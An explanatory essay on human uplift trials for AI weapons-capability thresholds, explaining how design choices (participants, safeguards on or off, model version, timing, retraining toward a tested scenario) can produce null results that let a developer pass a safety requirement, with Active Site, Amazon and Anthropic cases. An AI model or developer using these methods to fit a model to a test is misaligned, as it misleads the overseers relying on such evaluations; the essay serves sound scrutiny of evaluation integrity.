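# How the Design of Human Uplift Trials Can Be Shaped to Pass an AI Safety Requirement

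## How a human uplift trial works and why a developer may want a particular result

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to an AI system. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Uplift is the improvement that the AI causes. The method is the randomised controlled trial used in medicine, with a chatbot in place of the drug. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials in fields including biology, cybersecurity, software engineering and medicine. In AI safety, the task usually stands in for dangerous work, such as making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network.

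Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers on its own, are cheaper to run than uplift trials. Large language models (the systems behind chatbots) now beat human experts on several biology benchmarks. But a benchmark score doesn't show whether people with little training could get the same knowledge out of the model, notice its errors and use what they learned. Uplift trials test how such people do with the model's help, and developers and governments increasingly rely on the results when they decide whether and how to release a model.

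The meaning of "uplift" is less settled than this suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, contrasts several usages: the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift to harmful tasks, researchers at the think tank RAND count any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used the word for the change from one model version to the next. The word also implies an improvement, but some trials find none.

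### From recruitment to verdict

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which this section uses as an example. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. It gave 153 of them five hands-on tasks that together modelled a workflow of concern, with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

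The team first recruited adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, advertising around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. Of those who joined, 81% were undergraduates. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

The team pre-registered the trial before anyone started, by depositing a dated record of the design and the main outcome. It added a fuller statistical plan after the start, but before the analysts knew which participants had used the AI. Pre-registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a comparison after seeing the data, because a large data set offers so many that they can nearly always find one that looks good.

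Participants were then randomly assigned to the two groups. If they could choose, the keen and the technically confident might prefer the AI group, and the trial would measure those traits along with the AI's help. With random assignment, the groups still differ a little, but only by chance, and statistics can estimate how large such differences are likely to be. At Active Site, an independent statistician made the draw with a program that took its random numbers from a public service of the US standards institute NIST, so nobody could quietly repeat the draw until the groups looked right. The draw put 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the control group.

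Both groups could use the internet. The AI group could also use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off. For the control group, the team blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries on search pages. All participants had taken the same four-hour course in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group.

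Scoring was blind, so the people who judged the work did not know whose it was. Participants submitted samples under code names. Two coordinators with no part in the design or analysis delivered the samples, and staff shuffled those from both groups together before measuring them. Participants cannot be blinded, since they know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations changed over the weeks. The control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it had.

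The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control group. The P value was 0.759, which means that if the AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Researchers usually express such a result as a difference or a ratio, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 10 succeed without the AI and 20 with it. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference and 2 as a ratio. If the task is so hard that only 1 person succeeds without the AI and 2 with it, the ratio is still 2, but the difference is only 1 point, which could be due to one lucky participant. If the task is easy enough that 80 succeed without the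 AI and 90 with it, the difference is again 10 points, but the ratio is only about 1.1. A rule requiring safeguards when AI doubles the success rate would therefore apply to the first and second trials, while a rule requiring them when AI raises it by 10 points would apply to the first and third.

For the Active Site trial, the difference is about minus 1.4 points and the ratio is 0.79, so the AI group's observed success rate was slightly lower. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. This range includes an AI that cuts the success rate by about three quarters and one that multiplies it by about two and a half. The trial therefore had a null result, meaning it found no statistically significant uplift, but this does not show that there is none. Hong and colleagues write that the small number of successes in both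 groups limits what can be concluded from the comparison.

Other measures from the same eight weeks lean the other way. When the team broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. After seeing the data, the team also built a model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated a success ratio of 1.42 on a "typical" task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. These findings don't overturn the main result, which the team had named in advance and reported first. But they show that the choice of main measure matters a great deal, and someone has to make it before the trial begins.

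People also disagree about what the result means. Some took it as proof that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text cannot convey, others as proof that the models of mid-2025 were too weak. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND. In one task, the original coding had 56 members of the AI group getting past an early planning step. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had gone on to work from a plan that could have succeeded, partly because the models gave bad advice. Since 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their analysis is a reconstruction after the fact, and nobody can know how the other 27 would have done with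 a better plan. Still, a developer who cited the 2025 null result as evidence about a 2026 model would have a weak case.

### How a result comes to bind a developer

A trial result can trigger extra duties for a developer only through a capability threshold, a written description of what a model must be able to do before those duties apply. Some thresholds are in frameworks that companies write for themselves, and some laws now require companies to have such frameworks and follow them.

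Anthropic's handling of its 2026 models shows how this works. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon capable of such damage. The same thresholds appear in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

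In the June 2026 system card (the test report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic listed uplift trials among the evidence on these thresholds. In one, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three with only the internet. In another, five teams of three worked on a biological scenario. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and applied the corresponding safeguards: real-time classifiers, control over who may bypass them, a bounty programme for finding vulnerabilities, and security against theft of the model. It concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also added new classifiers that restrict frontier biology research for ordinary users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reached the same verdict on the successor models,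 "with some uncertainty".

Staff weigh the trials alongside expert testing and automated tests, without a fixed formula, and a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. In the chemical tests for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant uplift over people who had only the internet, but the model still fell short of CB-2 because that threshold requires a substitute for world-class expertise, not just uplift. The strongest sign pointing toward CB-2 came from a crop-protection exercise, in which two of three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams of specialists, with every team using the model. Anthropic therefore has discretion over which exercises to run, how to weigh them and where to set the threshold.

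The threshold itself can also change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and Anthropic now reports that its models may give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new wording. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold strictly harder to cross and the change a weakening of the policy. He also complained that the system card described the change as a clarification when the policy itself called it a revision. He objects that the new wording treats the shortage of top experts as the only obstacle that matters. The narrower wording has some justification, since a threshold that nearly every capable model crosses no longer separates one model from another. But an uplift trial can no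 longer come close to settling whether a model crosses the threshold, as it could have under the old wording.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2. But it objects that this finding depends mostly on the subjective judgement of a few specialists, perhaps fewer than ten and only three for the chemical part. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of the chemical and biological evidence, though the company had given outsiders access for other kinds of risk.

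### Why a null result is usually the convenient one

Compliance pressure is the incentive that arises when a trial result triggers or lifts an obligation on the sponsor, the party that pays for or commissions the trial. The sponsor has reason to prefer a finding of no uplift, which usually costs it nothing. A finding of uplift can require it to build and run classifiers, vet customers, delay the release and tighten security. Classifiers can also reduce sales by blocking harmless work, and Anthropic acknowledges that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some.

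Null results are also easy to get, which makes the problem worse. In a trial of a new drug, the sponsor normally wants to show an effect. Vague measurements, too few patients and poor adherence all tend to hide that effect, so the sponsor has a selfish reason to run the trial well. In an uplift trial run under compliance pressure, the sponsor may want a null result instead. Uplift tends to be hidden when the trial has too few participants (and so low statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect), when they have too little time or barely know how to use the AI, and when hardly anyone can finish the tasks. A sponsor that wants a null result has no selfish reason to fix these problems, and it can leave them in place without doing anything wrong, simply by declining to spend more.

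There are pressures in the opposite direction, of at least three kinds.

- Funding follows perceived danger. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. A field that lives on such money has some interest in the danger being real.
- Advocates have positions to defend. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue with colleagues at SecureBio that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor protection against misuse. A trial in which AI carried novices past that barrier would suit their argument.
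- Developers advertise ability. In its launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the company boasted that a model which Mythos 5 had trained beat one recently published in *Science* at a hundredth of the size. Its September system card places Mythos 5.1 ahead on most of its life-science benchmarks.

None of this is evidence that anyone distorted a result. SecureBio may well be right about laboratory skill, and an organization that studies a danger needs funding whether or not the danger is large.

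A developer's wish to advertise its model mostly doesn't cancel the pressure to comply with safety requirements, because the two apply to different tests. The developer can use benchmarks in protein design and coding to sell the model, while its obligations depend on the weapons trial. It can therefore want high benchmark scores and a finding of low uplift in the trial, and the same model can get both without contradiction. Errors in either direction also do harm outside the company. Overestimating what AI can do leads to misplaced reliance on it and safeguards that shut out honest researchers, while underestimating it leads to complacency and too little spending on safety.

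### What stays in the sponsor's hands

It is harder to train a model toward an outcome measured in people than toward a benchmark score. A developer can run a benchmark overnight on every new version and adjust the training until the score changes. The Active Site trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time (153 people, 37 sessions attended on average, four hours each) for one result. That result also depended on participants' habits, which training a model does not change. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer can still make a model less forthcoming on the subject of a trial, but it cannot tune the result in small steps.

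The trial is much easier to adjust than the model. When a developer runs a trial on its own model, it decides which version of the AI the participants get and with which safeguards, who takes part and how experienced they are with AI, what the control group may use, which tasks represent the dangerous activity, and what counts as success. It also sets the time allowed, the number of participants and the decision rule that turns the data into a pass or a fail. These choices are the trial's design parameters. *Principles and Guidelines* refers to "many hidden degrees of freedom" in such trials and finds no common standard that would limit them.

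The question a trial answers is also a design choice. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate how well users do with today's AI and how well they would do a few years after release, once they have learned to use it. A decision about release often depends on how well users would eventually do, but a trial with beginners measures how well they do now.

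The 16 studies that came up in those interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and most recruited whoever was easiest to reach. Seven focused at least partly on worst-case misuse. Three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, and published reports often omit details of method on safety grounds. A sponsor can also choose not to run a trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported one. Its groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte did the grading.

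A sponsor can give some of this control away. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, partly funded Active Site. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the advisory board and advised on the trial's design. Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over the design. They also warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, the use that would most tempt a developer under compliance pressure.

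### Three ways to the same design

A developer might run a trial that gives participants a single day and produces a null result. There are three quite different possible explanations for the one-day limit.

In one story, the developer deliberately manipulates the trial. It knows from a pilot that the AI's help begins to show on the third day, and it ends the trial before then. In another, the team makes a motivated choice among defensible options. It considers one day and five, and can make a respectable case for either, but a finding of uplift would delay the launch and nobody in the company has a reason to argue for five. The team settles on one day without intending to hide anything, and its members may sincerely believe that they chose on the merits. In the third story, the developer faces an honest constraint, because the specialists whom the trial needs can spare only one day.

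Genuine practical constraints are common in trials, and the changes they force can look like tampering from outside. After the Active Site trial had ended, the team lowered the threshold for success on one task to a fifth of its original level, because the trial could supply participants with only small amounts of a key material. It also replaced its pre-registered statistical test, which is unreliable when so few people succeed. The team disclosed both changes and made them before the analysts knew who had used the AI, so nobody could tell which group would benefit.

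An outsider who has only the published design can rarely tell whether a developer chose a weak trial deliberately, out of complacency or for lack of specialists. The reason hardly matters for the safety requirement, because a one-day trial misses what happens on the third day in all three cases. Looking for bad intent would catch only the deliberate case, and only if someone left a record of it. Pre-registration helps against changes made after the data come in, but it does nothing about a design that was weak from the start. A sponsor can pre-register a one-day trial, follow the plan exactly and publish everything.

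## The AI under test: training, version and safeguards

A pre-registered plan constrains the participants and analysts, but the developer can still retrain the model before the trial, choose its version, tools and safeguards (the refusals, filters and classifiers that stop a model from giving dangerous help), and change any of these during the trial. Retraining is the obvious worry, because training a model on a benchmark's questions makes its score misleading.

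### Training toward a benchmark and toward a trial

A benchmark score can change without any change in what the model can do for a user. If the questions and answers get into the training data, the model can reproduce the answers and still fail at similar questions. Conversely, a developer that wants a low score on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge can train the model to refuse those particular questions or get them wrong. The score then falls, but someone who rephrases a question still gets the answer.

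Participants in an uplift trial write their own prompts for hours or weeks, and graders score what the participants produce, not what the model writes. There is no answer key to leak, so training can lower the result only by making the model less useful to those participants on that task. A developer that tries to cheat this way has to remove some of the help that the safety requirement is meant to limit.

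Training toward a target also takes many measurements, and trials are expensive to repeat. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says that a large trial of this kind took a four-person team more than a year. Benchmarks can cost about as much to build. METR gives estimates of $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. But a trial needs new participants for each new model, so it is not a benchmark "that you can just rerun", as a university researcher told Paskov and colleagues.

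These are good reasons to trust a trial more than a benchmark, but a trial can still mislead. A model that has become less useful for the trial's task may be as useful as before for other dangerous work. A developer can exploit this with two trials rather than hundreds of measurements, using the first to find where the model helps and the second to show that it no longer does.

### The Amazon study and its retest

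Amazon has followed that sequence, though there is no sign that it meant to game the test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that Amazon ran with the outside assessor Nemesys Insights on a model it had not yet released. Participants planned attacks, on paper only, in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. The team invited more than 7,000 people, vetted the roughly 2,000 who registered and ended with 527 usable participants, although the group sizes in the results add up to 531. All were non-experts, and the limits on their education differed by domain.

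The study had three groups of about 45 people in most domains. The control group spent one six-hour day planning with ordinary internet search. The AI group spent the same day planning with the model, which had an invented name so that nobody could identify it. The crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then returned for four hours on a second day to revise their plans with its help.

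This gave the team two measures of uplift. For plans made from scratch, it compared the AI group with everyone who had worked without the model on the first day. For revised plans, it compared the crossover group's second version with their first. Nobody revised a plan without the AI, so some of any improvement between versions could come from the four extra hours of work. This would overstate uplift, which is against the developer's interest.

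Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Facilitators had removed remarks that would reveal this, such as mentions of what the chatbot had said. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security rated each plan, and another expert joined when their scores were far apart.

Only the radiological domain met the study's criteria for material uplift, which required a statistically significant effect of at least a minimum size. The clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans made from scratch. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical cases they rated and 68% of the radiological ones, so a test of the model's output alone would not have distinguished the two domains. The comparison between groups was needed to show that chemical plans made with the model were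 not materially better than those made without it.

In response, Amazon added training data aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified and updated its content filter. In follow-up testing under the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues cover that retest in one sentence and don't report how many people took part, whether any of them had taken part before, which scenarios they worked on or who ran the sessions. Their paper is mainly about method, so the brevity may not mean much, but it leaves the paper's most important result with the least supporting evidence.

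### A safer model or a better fit

Amazon may be right about what the retest shows. The study found a danger, the developer trained the model to stop contributing to it and added a filter as a second barrier, and people now get less help. This is how a safety requirement is supposed to work, and a developer that found uplift and did nothing would deserve far more criticism. Training the model not to give the help that the study found could also make it more cautious about related requests.

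Training may also have fitted the model to the test. The study describes one scenario for each domain, with a fixed material, target, budget and type of attacker. Training data aimed at the help people received in that scenario could teach the model to withhold that help while still assisting with another material or method. A retest using the same scenario would miss this. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the pathways a study left out, which is a greater concern when the developer has trained the model on the tested pathway. The study also produced 6,829 conversations between participants and the model. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether any of them went into the training data, but a developer who has such a record can predict unusually well what the next participants will ask.

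Chance could have helped too. In a table comparing their study with earlier ones, Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as "slightly above" the threshold. If a model's true uplift is exactly at a threshold, a repeat of the trial on the unchanged model will give a result below it about half the time. When a developer retests only the domains that failed, chance can turn a fail into a pass but not the reverse.

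The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to retest the model on new scenarios from the same domain that the people who trained it had never seen. Uplift should stay low in the new scenarios if the training reduced the danger, but reappear if the training only fitted the model to the original test. The retest would also need new participants in both groups, because people who have already planned the task know more about it. A more knowledgeable control group would do better without the AI, which would shrink the measured uplift even if the model were no safer.

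Running the old version of the model alongside the new one would help distinguish a real change from chance. The old version would serve as a positive control, a condition that should improve performance if the trial can detect an improvement. If the old model still produces uplift in the fresh scenarios and the new one doesn't, luck and a weak retest are both unlikely explanations. If neither produces uplift, the retest has shown very little.

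Someone other than the developer should choose the scenarios and keep them secret until the sessions begin. Nemesys is an outside firm, but its staff helped write the criteria and co-authored the paper, so a tester with no part in the first study would be more convincing. Gupta and colleagues also list follow-up work, and the only high-priority item is to investigate why and where the model helped people make radiological plans. They don't report an answer, though one would itself be evidence, since a developer that knows the cause can check whether it is gone.

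Safeguard test results may only partly carry over to new material. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested safeguards for AI assistants in biology, first on a set of requests used to calibrate them and then on 104 new matched pairs. On the new pairs, the safeguards still singled out risky requests, but they interfered with more than 20% of the harmless ones, which exceeded the study's limit. Only testing on new pairs could reveal that the second result did not carry over. Mahato tested automated safeguards without human participants, which makes such a check far cheaper than a second trial.

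Shared tasks would make it easier to fit an AI to a trial. Several experts in the RAND interviews want standard task libraries, which would save money and make trials comparable. Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers might then converge on whatever is easy to measure. A developer could also train its AI on the library, and a trial would then lose much of its advantage over a benchmark. Keeping some tasks secret would preserve that advantage but make the trial less open.

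### Safeguards on or off

A developer can change the result far more easily by choosing whether to test the model with its safeguards on. Suppose that 10 of 100 people succeed at a task with only the internet, 30 succeed with a model that has no safeguards, and 12 succeed with the same model when its usual filters are on. The uplift ratio is 3 without the safeguards and 1.2 with them. Under a rule that applies when AI doubles the success rate, the developer would fail if the trial used the model without safeguards and pass if it used the model with them.

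A developer can honestly run either kind of trial, because they answer different questions. A trial with the safeguards off estimates what the model could do for someone who gets around them or steals the model, while one with them on estimates what an ordinary user gets from the product. The second kind becomes a problem when a developer uses it to decide whether safeguards are necessary. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon says that a development team will apply appropriate safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. If the safeguards are already on during the test, they can keep the model below the threshold, and the developer can conclude that they aren't required. The developer could then weaken them later without breaking any rule.

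Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such a result is to interpret. It describes an uplift study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants, which also found meaningful uplift in the radiological domain. (Neither paper states whether the two describe the same study.) Amazon responded with richer filters and more monitoring, and Krishna and colleagues mention no retest. They treat the low result in the other three domains as confirmation that Amazon's existing safety systems work, but a model that knew too little to help would have produced the same result. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed one group using the model with its safeguards and another using it without them.

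Some trials have tested several versions of a model. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies includes a three-group trial from 2024, in which Anthropic gave 30 experts access to Claude 3 in both its ordinary form and a "helpful-only" form, trained to help without the usual refusals. The trial found no significant uplift.

"Safeguards off" can mean several things, since a refusal can come from the model's own training or from a separate filter. Active Site switched off the classifiers, but Hong and colleagues don't describe the models as helpful-only, so some trained refusals may have remained. The layers are easy to confuse. Mahato found that two of six set-ups passed the study's rule for handling risky requests, but both passed because of the same behaviour in the underlying Claude Opus model, and the safeguards added on top contributed no gain.

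Leaving the safeguards on doesn't guarantee a null result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours to work on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. That second figure is self-reported, and the screen-based tasks are closer to what chatbots do well than laboratory work is. Still, the study suggests that the safeguards on those models were a weak barrier even to people with no special skill. Whether to leave safeguards on matters more when they are stronger, because a volunteer may give up after a refusal, while a determined attacker would keep trying.

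### Which version and which tools

A developer usually has several variants of a model, including early and late versions from the same training run, larger and smaller models in one family, and versions set to reason for more or less time before answering. A sponsor that wants a null result can test a weaker member of the family and let readers assume that the finding covers the rest. For Nova 2.0 Lite's automated weapons-knowledge tests, Krishna and colleagues reported the best result from three reasoning settings, which is the right approach for a safety test, but they don't say which setting the participants in the uplift study used.

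They also write that their evaluations are "indicative" of Nova Act, an Amazon product that automates work in user interfaces and runs on a custom version of the model. This may well be true for the model's knowledge, but it is less obvious for uplift, because a product that can carry out steps for its user may help in ways that a chat window can't.

Tools can change a result even when the model stays the same. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants were not getting the most out of the models. Better software around a model could close some of that gap without further training of the model or the user. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their own trial's result to models with added tools, such as friendlier interfaces or links to laboratory automation, and point to newer biology-specific systems that make fewer errors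 in analysing genetic sequences. A developer that tests a chatbot without such tools and then sells it with them has tested a weaker product than the one it sells.

### Changes during the trial

The AI can also change after the first session. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues about preparing a cybersecurity study with publicly available models that could run code and install software tools. The researchers later saw "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" because the provider had updated it, and they could no longer use the earlier version. The interviewee warned that a provider could make such an update during a three-month study without the researchers knowing.

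Suppose the imaginary model from the safeguards example raises the success rate from 10% to 30% in the first month of a three-month trial. The developer then tightens the model's refusals, and the rate falls to 12% for the remaining two months. If equal numbers of people take part each month, the AI group's average is 18%, which matches neither version's rate. That is 1.8 times the original 10%, so a rule that applies at a doubling would not take effect, even though the first version tripled the success rate.

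Active Site openly changed the available models during its trial. When the trial began on 26 June 2025, the AI group could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3. The team added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so participants had GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for only the last five. Everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, which kept the comparison with the control group fair. But participants could switch freely among three companies' models, so the result measures access to a changing set of chatbots, and no developer could use it to judge a single model.

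The interviewed experts propose that the provider guarantee a fixed version of the model, with an identifier, for the length of the study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but outside researchers then depend on the developer's cooperation. It also means the tested model is more out of date by the time the study ends.

### When the result arrives after the next model

Active Site's last session was on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. Developers now replace their models much faster than that. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor's on 1 September. An eight-week trial that started on the day of the June release would have left at most about five weeks for scoring, analysis and review before the next model came out. METR's account suggests that experienced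 teams can work faster without losing rigour, but the time participants spend in a laboratory is hard to shorten.

A developer can therefore have a sound null result for a model it no longer sells. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests how much more a newer model could help. In the task whose planning step they re-examined, 60 of the 77 people in Active Site's AI group requested materials and 12 finished. The success rate was 16% for the whole group, but 41% for the 29 who had a workable plan. If a newer model had given all 60 a workable plan and they had succeeded at that same 41% rate, about 25 people would have finished, or 32% of the group. The control group's rate would not have changed. This probably overestimates the newer model's effect, because the people who found a workable plan in 2025 may have been more able than the rest. Even so, improving one planning step could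 have doubled the AI group's success rate at that task.

Testing before release, as Amazon did, avoids most of the delay. It works best for short trials. The results apply to the released model only if the developer stops changing the model after the test or shows that later changes added no dangerous ability. Benchmarks can help show the latter.

Delay also weakens a null result more than a finding of uplift. If a trial finds uplift, a more capable successor with the same safeguards will probably provide at least as much, so the finding remains a good reason for caution. A null result can't be assumed to hold for a more capable model. A developer under compliance pressure therefore has good reason to order a new trial after a finding of uplift, but little reason to hurry one after a null result.

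## Who takes part and how well they use AI

People can get very different amounts of help from the same model on the same task, partly because they differ in how much they know about the subject and how well they use AI. A sponsor influences both factors through whom it recruits, and either can be enough to change a verdict.

### Why uplift may peak in the middle

People who know very little about a subject may fail with or without AI, because they can't tell good advice from bad, don't know what to ask next and may not be able to carry out correct instructions. Experts may succeed either way, because they already know most of what they could learn from the model. AI can help most with people in between, who can follow and check its advice but couldn't have worked it out alone.

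The success rates in this table are invented, but they show how much the choice of population could matter.

| Population | Control group | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No science education | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1.5 |
| Some undergraduate science | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 2.25 |
| Experts in the field | 85% | 90% | 5 points | 1.06 |

Suppose a rule requires safeguards when AI doubles the success rate. Only a trial of the middle population would trigger it. A sponsor could also recruit equal numbers from all three populations, which sounds thorough. About 36% of the control group and 46% of the AI group would then succeed, a ratio of only 1.3. The model would pass even though it more than doubles the success rate for a third of the people tested.

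The level of expertise at which people gain the most from AI depends on the task. If most experts can't solve a problem on their own, they may gain the most from AI, while everyone else fails even with it. Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise helps explain why trained researchers have worked successfully with AI in other studies while Active Site's novices gained little. Experts can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers.

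It is plausible that AI helps people with moderate biology experience most, but the main trials don't test this. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience changed the AI's effect on one laboratory task, keeping cells alive and growing, and found no clear sign that it did. But 84% of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the trial had few people with moderate experience and no experts. Zhang included experts but let them use only the internet, so that trial doesn't show how much AI would have helped them. On a test of practical virology knowledge, those experts scored 22%, while novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it.

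### Who counts as a novice

Active Site and Amazon both studied people without expertise, but they drew the line in different places.

| Trial | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site, laboratory biology | None | Two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques |
| Amazon, chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished degree in the field, or equivalent experience |
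| Amazon, biological | One college-level course in microbiology or a related life science | An unfinished degree in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Amazon, radiological | One college-level course that covers radiation | An unfinished degree in physics or a related field, with relevant courses |
| Amazon, nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Active Site's rule limits participants' laboratory experience but not their knowledge of biology, so a biology student with years of lectures but almost no laboratory work could join. Half of the participants came from biological fields. Participants also had to be free for weekday sessions through most of the summer, which suits students much better than people with jobs.

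The participants probably also had above-average reasoning ability. At the end of the trial, 127 of them took a test of non-verbal reasoning on which the general population averages 100, and they averaged about 115. This score predicted success at the cell task better than biology or AI experience did. A score 15 points higher was associated with nearly double the odds of success, and the pattern was similar in both groups. So a sponsor can raise success rates in both groups by advertising at good universities, even if its eligibility rules don't mention ability.

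Amazon set a minimum level of technical education because, Gupta and colleagues argue, people with none can't act on a model's guidance and so add little risk. By that reasoning, a group with no minimum should show less uplift. The nuclear group had no minimum, and the study found no material uplift there. Gupta and colleagues defend the exception by saying that ordinary physics courses teach little about weapons and none teaches smuggling, the main route in the nuclear scenario. That is reasonable, but because the rules differ by domain, a difference in uplift between two domains may partly reflect who took part.

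They give two reasons for the maximum. The first is that skilled people would inflate measured uplift, because their existing ability would get mixed up with the AI's help. This argument is weak when the trial is randomised, because skilled people would end up in both groups and raise both success rates. If they had little left to gain, including them would shrink the measured uplift, as in the invented table. The second reason is much better. Most companies' safety frameworks are concerned with whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, which excludes experts.

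Who takes part also depends on which eligible people volunteer. Amazon's team recruited through professors, student mailing lists and social media, and only about 7% of the people it invited were included in the results. Volunteers for a study of weapons planning may well be more curious, more confident or more in need of money than those who ignored the invitation. Even with random assignment, the trial measures AI's effect only on the kind of people who volunteer.

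### Skill with AI

An employee of an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that "you will not see much uplift" with complete beginners at generative AI, but that the same people might succeed if they had six months to learn. In the invented table, 45% of the middle population succeed with AI. If the sponsor recruited people with the same scientific background who had barely used a chatbot, perhaps only 25% would succeed. The ratio would fall from 2.25 to 1.25, and the model would pass.

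Active Site tried to avoid this problem with its four-hour course before random assignment. The course covered how to write good prompts, upload documents and images, and deal with made-up answers. It used generic exercises and no examples from the trial's tasks. Afterwards, participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) over the eight weeks.

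In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although they had learned how to in the course and a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. The true figure may be lower, because the count covers only uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models. The records from Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use, lacked the files.

Neither heavier AI use nor uploading more images predicted success at the cell task. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that effective use may require more prompting skill than participants had. That is plausible, but participants chose how much to use the AI, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from somewhat lower odds of success for heavy users to odds 2.7 times as high.

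The evidence on earlier experience with AI is no clearer. People who reported more experience did slightly worse at the cell task in the AI group and slightly better in the control group. This is the opposite of what the AI company's employee would expect, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Self-reported experience is also a poor measure of skill, since someone can use a chatbot every day to write emails and never learn to question it about an experiment.

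Zhang's novices were probably more skilled at using AI than Active Site's participants, since some had experience in writing prompts and testing language models. They also gained far more from AI, but the tasks were very different, so skill may explain little of the gap. On a molecular biology test, Zhang's novices still scored lower with AI (25%) than models did working alone (49%).

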